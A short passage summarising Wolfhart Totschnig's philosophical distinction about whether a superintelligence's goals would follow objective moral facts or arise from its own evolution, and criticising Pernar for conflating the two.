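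The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig distinguishes two possibilities. If there are objective facts about what one ought to do, he expects a superintelligence to discover them and set its goals accordingly. If human values are instead a product of human evolution, a superintelligence's goals should be a product of its own evolution and may be quite different from ours. Pernar conflated the two, basing his account of where values come from on the second possibility and his prediction about AI on the first.
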